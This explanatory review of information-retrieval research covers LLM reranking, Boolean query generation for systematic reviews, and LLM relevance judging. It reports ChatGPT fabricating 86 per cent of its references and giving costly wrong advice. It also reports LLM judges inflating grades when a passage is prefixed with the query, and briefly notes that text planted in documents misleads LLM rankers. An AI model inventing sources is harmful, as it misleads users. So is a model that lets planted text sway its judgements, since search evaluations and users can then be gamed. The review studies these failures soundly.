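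All of these tests used models that are now several generations old. The percentages from 2023 describe an early ChatGPT answering one style of question, so they aren't good estimates for the chatbots of 2026. The effect of wrong pages is more likely to have lasted, because any system that relies on what it retrieves can retrieve something false. The older results don't measure how often a current model would notice the error.

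### Invented references

A reader could catch some wrong answers by checking their sources, provided that the sources exist. In *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers*, Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik (2023) tested whether ChatGPT's sources exist by asking it 160 questions about growing crops and requesting evidence for each answer. They chose agriculture because they had a public set of questions with known answers, and because Shaik, an agricultural scientist, could check the replies.

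ChatGPT produced 450 references, of which 385, or 86 per cent, did not exist. The fakes were convincing because many cited a real volume of a leading journal and listed real scientists as authors, though some of those scientists worked in medicine. Most of the real references were Wikipedia pages, whose titles are easy to guess.

The team checked 50 of the real references against ChatGPT's claims and found that 39 gave no support, six gave partial support and five gave full support. The answers with those five references were still wrong or only partly correct. Across all 160 questions, 13 per cent of the answers were fully correct and 49 per cent were wrong. In one answer, ChatGPT recommended herbicides for sowthistle, a weed that is resistant to them, which could have cost a grower a lot of money.

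The 86 per cent figure doesn't apply to other subjects or models. In *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024), 39 per cent of references from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in the crop study, were fictional, compared with 23 per cent from GPT-4. GPT-4's responses identified a reference as fictional 84 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-3.5.

Zuccon and Koopman later returned to hallucination, in which a model makes up facts or sources. In *RARR Unraveled* (2025), written with Ross, Khramtsova and colleagues, they examined the separate components of RARR, a method that looks for evidence on what a language model has written and then edits the text to fit. Digital Health CRC, an Australian research organisation, lists the paper under a project on extracting data from electronic medical records, where an invented detail could affect a patient's care. *A Comprehensive Survey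 of Hallucination Mitigation Techniques in Large Language Models* (2024) had already reported that RARR needs a lot of computing power and tends to keep claims for which it has found no source.

A model given real documents before it answers has much less need to invent references, but it can still cite the documents wrongly. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) describes false citations as a critical weakness of retrieval-augmented systems and proposes a way to detect them from a model's internal workings.

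## Language models as parts of a search engine

A chatbot that answers from retrieved documents depends on the search that finds them. Zuccon's group also uses language models inside the search engine, where a model can rank documents, write queries, or judge relevance in place of human assessors.

### Ranking documents by prompt

Language models are too slow to read a whole collection for every query. Instead, a fast word-matching formula picks perhaps 100 candidates, and the model puts them in a better order, which is called reranking. *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking* (Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) compares the existing ways of prompting a model to rerank without training it to rank, and adds a new one.

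A pointwise prompt contains one document. It can include a yes-or-no question about whether the document is relevant, and the system then sorts the documents by the probability the model gives to "yes". Ranking 100 documents takes 100 calls to the model, which can run at the same time, but scores from separate calls may not be comparable. A pairwise prompt contains two documents and a question about which is more relevant. Comparing every pair of 100 documents in both orders takes 100 × 99 = 9,900 calls. A listwise prompt contains several documents and an instruction to write out their labels in order of relevance. Generating the list is slow, and the model sometimes gets the format wrong or outputs a refusal instead of a list.

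A setwise prompt also contains several documents, but the model has to give only the label of the most relevant one. To find the best of 100 documents, the system can keep the most relevant document found so far and compare it with new ones in each call. With two documents in each prompt, each call eliminates one document, so eliminating the other 99 takes 99 calls. With four documents in each prompt, each call eliminates three, so 99 / 3 = 33 calls are enough. In general, finding the best of *N* documents with *c* in each prompt takes (*N* − 1) / (*c* − 1) calls, rounded up.

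A results page lists several documents, so the system has to find more than the single best one. Bubble sort makes a new pass through the remaining documents for each place and can stop after ten places. Heap sort makes fewer calls to the language model by reusing earlier comparisons. It arranges the documents in a tree and compares each parent with all its children in one call. If a child ranks higher, it swaps places with the parent. Once every parent ranks above its children, the best document is at the top. The system removes it, moves another document into the gap and reorders only the affected branch to find the next best.

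Zhuang and colleagues tested the prompts on queries from TREC's deep learning track, which supplies short web passages that people have graded for relevance. The table shows results for the 2019 queries using a model with 3 billion parameters. Each Setwise prompt contained three documents. The score, nDCG@10, ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results.

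| Method | nDCG@10 | Calls per query | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching only | 0.506 | none | not given |
| Pointwise (yes or no) | 0.650 | 100 | 1.5 |
| Listwise | 0.569 | 245 | 71.4 |
| Pairwise, all pairs | 0.713 | 9,900 | 254.9 |
| Pairwise, heap sort | 0.705 | 242 | 20.5 |
| Setwise, heap sort | 0.693 | 130 | 9.6 |
| Setwise, bubble sort | 0.705 | 467 | 35.2 |

With heap sort, setwise prompting used about half as many model calls and half as much time as pairwise prompting, but scored 0.012 lower. The times come from one graphics card and a model that is now old, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute times.

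The setwise method trailed the pairwise one by slightly more on eight other collections, where the same model averaged 0.475 with setwise heap sort and 0.488 with pairwise heap sort. Word matching averaged 0.436. On one of these collections, Touché, which covers controversial questions, setwise heap sort scored only 0.283, while word matching scored 0.442. Every other prompt except the listwise one that generates a full list also made the word-matching ranking worse. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Podolak, Perić and colleagues (2025) independently repeated the main experiments and confirmed the trade-off between efficiency and accuracy.

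Text planted in documents can also mislead language-model rankers, as Zuccon's group reported in 2026.

### Reasoning and longer prompts

With the original setwise prompt, the model answers without writing out its reasoning. In *Rank-R1*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had the model write out its reasoning before choosing among 20 documents. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to generate the kinds of replies that were rewarded. A reply received a reward of 1 if it followed the required format and picked the document that a person had labelled relevant, and 0 otherwise, so nobody had to write examples of good reasoning. A version of the paper appeared at SIGIR's 2026 conference.

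The model wrote eight replies to each training query, and the training method scored each reply against the group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight replies are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right reply gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, no reply is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the rewards.

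Reasoning helped most with the largest model and hard questions. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions on subjects such as biology, code and mathematics, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.180 with the plain setwise prompt, 0.193 when prompted to reason, and 0.205 after reinforcement learning. About half the gain came from the prompt. Supervised training, in which the model learns to give the labelled answer directly, lowered the score to 0.167. With 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of training scored almost the same, and on everyday web queries reinforcement learning had no clear advantage at any model size.

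When Zhuang and colleagues compared Rank-R1 with a supervised ranker at equal amounts of data, the two performed about equally well after the first 5 to 7 per cent, and supervised training took far less computing. They emphasise instead that Rank-R1 used only 18 per cent of the data that the supervised ranker used.

Models can now take much longer prompts. In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put all 100 candidate documents into one prompt and asked the model for the best and the worst. The best goes to the top of the final list and the worst to the bottom, and the model then chooses again from the remaining 98. Each call places two documents, so 50 calls rank all 100.

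Each prompt is much longer, so fewer calls don't necessarily mean less work. The model reads 100 documents, then 98, then 96, down to 2, for a total of 2,550 readings. Picking only the best each time takes 98 calls and 5,047 readings, with the first-stage scores settling the order of the last two. The two methods used about 255,000 and 507,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per query, which is almost the same ratio. The older setwise heap sort needed only 69,000 tokens to find a top ten. It was also faster, at 24 seconds against 42, and more accurate over those ten places, with an average score of 0.667 against 0.627 across nine models, though the difference in accuracy nearly disappeared for the larger models.

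Li and colleagues accept that their method mainly suits work where a system needs the complete ranking but doesn't need it quickly. One of their side experiments may be more useful for ordinary search. When they increased the number of documents per prompt in setwise bubble sort from three to 20, the number of calls per query fell from 452 to 49, while the score fell only from 0.690 to 0.689. With 50 or 100 documents per prompt, accuracy dropped sharply.

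### Writing queries that miss very little

Researchers conducting a systematic review want to find every relevant study, whereas someone searching the web usually wants a few good results. Missing some studies can bias the review's conclusion about, say, whether a treatment works. The researchers screen everything that their Boolean query returns, but screening cannot recover a study that the query missed. Specialist librarians can spend weeks on a single query.

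Recall is the share of all relevant studies that a query retrieves, and precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. Suppose a topic has 50 relevant studies, and a query returns 2,000 documents, including 42 of the 50. Its recall is 0.84 and its precision is 0.021. Experts' queries average almost exactly this recall and precision on a CLEF collection of 72 reviews of diagnostic tests. Experts accept screening about 50 documents for each relevant one to miss very few relevant studies.

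Soon after ChatGPT's release, Wang, Scells and colleagues tested it on this task in *Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?* (2023). Given only a review's title and instructions, ChatGPT wrote queries with a recall of 0.12 to 0.13 on the CLEF reviews. Adding an example of a good query raised recall to 0.50, with a precision of 0.075. A team using these queries would have far less to screen but would miss half the relevant studies. The researchers suggested them for rapid reviews, in which reviewers accept missing some studies to save time.

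Results were worse on a second collection, which had 40 reviews, where recall from a single prompt was no higher than 0.13. A four-step dialogue that started from a known relevant study raised recall to 0.52, but that figure came from using the starting study that worked best, which a reviewer couldn't know in advance. PubMed, a database of medical papers, indexes them under standard subject headings, but 55 per cent of the headings in ChatGPT's queries from the best single prompt didn't exist.

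In 2024, Staudinger and colleagues tried to reproduce the work and got a recall of at most 0.15 on the CLEF reviews. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*, traced most of the difference to how the two teams handled malformed queries. Models sometimes write queries with errors, such as unmatched brackets, that retrieve nothing. The 2023 team had discarded these and prompted the model again, but the 2024 team had not. When Wang and colleagues restored this check, a version of GPT-3.5 reached a recall of 0.51 with the same example prompt. They were defending their own result, but their explanation is specific enough for others to test.

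The reassessment also showed progress. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before replying, reached a recall of 0.65 on the CLEF reviews, with a precision of 0.11. Its recall was 19 percentage points below the experts' on those reviews and 15 points below on the second collection. But newer models were not always better, as GPT-4 had lower recall than the older GPT-3.5 with every prompt for writing a new query. In a case study on rabies vaccines, several models, including GPT-4, restricted the search to papers mentioning "systematic review" or "meta-analysis", which defeats the purpose because reviewers are looking for the original studies.

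Researchers can't easily train a model to imitate experts' queries, because the available collections are small and many of the queries are themselves poor. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBool*, used reinforcement learning instead. They took 32,794 published reviews and counted the papers cited in each one's results section as the relevant studies. A small model wrote queries for each topic, the team ran them on PubMed, and the reward depended on what came back. Apart from fixed bonuses and penalties, mainly for format and validity, the reward was

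*M* × [*r* + *r*^α × log₁₀₁(1 + 100*p*)]

where *r* is recall, *p* is precision and *M* sets the scale. The logarithm makes the first gains in precision count most, so that an improvement from 0.01 to 0.02 earns about 21 times as much as one from 0.51 to 0.52. The factor *r*^α reduces the credit for precision when recall is low. With α set at 2, a query that finds half the relevant studies gets only a quarter of that credit.

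The test used 1,000 reviews published after the base model's training data ended. The base model's best recall with any prompt was 0.35. Further training doubled this to 0.70, with a precision of 0.030. OpenAI's much larger o3 had almost the same recall, 0.69, and twice the precision, so AutoBool found about as many relevant studies but returned more irrelevant ones.

In that best setting, only 32 per cent of AutoBool's queries found more than 90 per cent of the relevant studies. Wang and colleagues report that AutoBool approaches the effectiveness of experts' queries while retrieving 10 to 16 times fewer documents. That leaves far less to read in a quick search, but it doesn't make up for missed studies in a full review. In *The Horseless Carriage of AI Search* (2026), Aaron Tay concluded that AutoBool had narrowed the gap on some datasets but that models were still not reliable enough to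 replace expert searchers.

### Judging relevance in place of people

Human assessors are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models make the relevance judgements in test collections. Earlier studies found that these judgements can rank search systems in much the same order as human judgements do. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found the individual judgements too generous.

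In one experiment, four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters graded passages from the 2019 and 2020 deep learning tracks on the same scale as TREC's assessors, from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Depending on the model and year, 45 to 67 per cent of the models' grades were higher than the human ones and only 5 to 12 per cent were lower. When the choice was just between relevant and not relevant, 19 to 45 per cent were too high. Some of that excess may arise because TREC counts a merely "related" passage as not relevant, while a model may reasonably call it relevant.

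The models' confidence did not help identify their errors. On the 2019 data, Gemma, a Google model, gave its label an average probability of 0.987 when it correctly accepted a passage and 0.989 when it wrongly accepted one. Comparing pairs of passages worked better than grading passages, as long as the models were consistent. A model changed its choice in 24 to 45 per cent of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the passages. When the choice stayed the same, it was correct 85 to 93 per cent of the time.

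Yu and colleagues also added one sentence to the start of passages that both people and models had labelled not relevant. When that sentence was the query itself, such as "do goldfish grow", Gemma gave most of the passages the top grade, while two of the other models mostly did not. The study used small models, short passages and one basic prompt, so its percentages may not apply to larger models. It had funding from Google, which developed Gemma, the most lenient grader of the four models.

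A judge that accepts irrelevant results can change which system wins if it accepts a larger share of them from one system than from the other. Suppose system A has a true precision at 10 of 0.5 and system B 0.4. If the judge accepts 30 per cent of the irrelevant results from each, their scores become 0.65 and 0.58, and A still wins. But if B's irrelevant results repeat the words of the query and the judge accepts 60 per cent of them, B scores 0.76 and wins. Results based on a model's judgements are therefore least reliable when the systems differ in the features that sway the judge. The risk is greater if similar models do both the ranking and the judging, since they may share preferences. The TREC scores for setwise ranking and Rank-R1 avoid this problem because they use human judgements.

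*NormasTCU* (2026), a study of a specialised Brazilian Portuguese collection, also found that language models judged relevance too generously. Their judgements were adequate for comparisons on nDCG@10, which takes account of rank, but not on precision at 10.

### What AI research could learn from search

In a 2025 paper, *Preaching to the ChoIR*, Demartini, Zuccon and ten colleagues argue that information retrieval researchers have faced such problems before. They compare AI research after ChatGPT to information retrieval at the end of the 1990s, when web search transformed the field. Researchers then were already arguing about whether benchmarks were reliable, how to reproduce results from systems that weren't public, how to protect privacy and copyright, and how to make large-scale systems efficient. The paper lists recommendations based on the field's experience and urges other information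 retrieval researchers to discuss them and take them to the AI field.

The dispute over ChatGPT's Boolean queries supports their point about reproducibility. The 2023 team had to use ChatGPT's web page, which didn't expose settings such as the random seed, so nobody can repeat that experiment exactly. Even with better-documented models, a missing validity check changed the conclusion.

The twelve acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Information retrieval is a much smaller field, and AI has the newer problem of data contamination, where a model's training data includes the test material. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule this out for their judges, because TREC's relevance labels are public. The AutoBool team reduced the risk by testing on reviews published after the model's training data ended, but those reviews lose this advantage as newer models train on later data.
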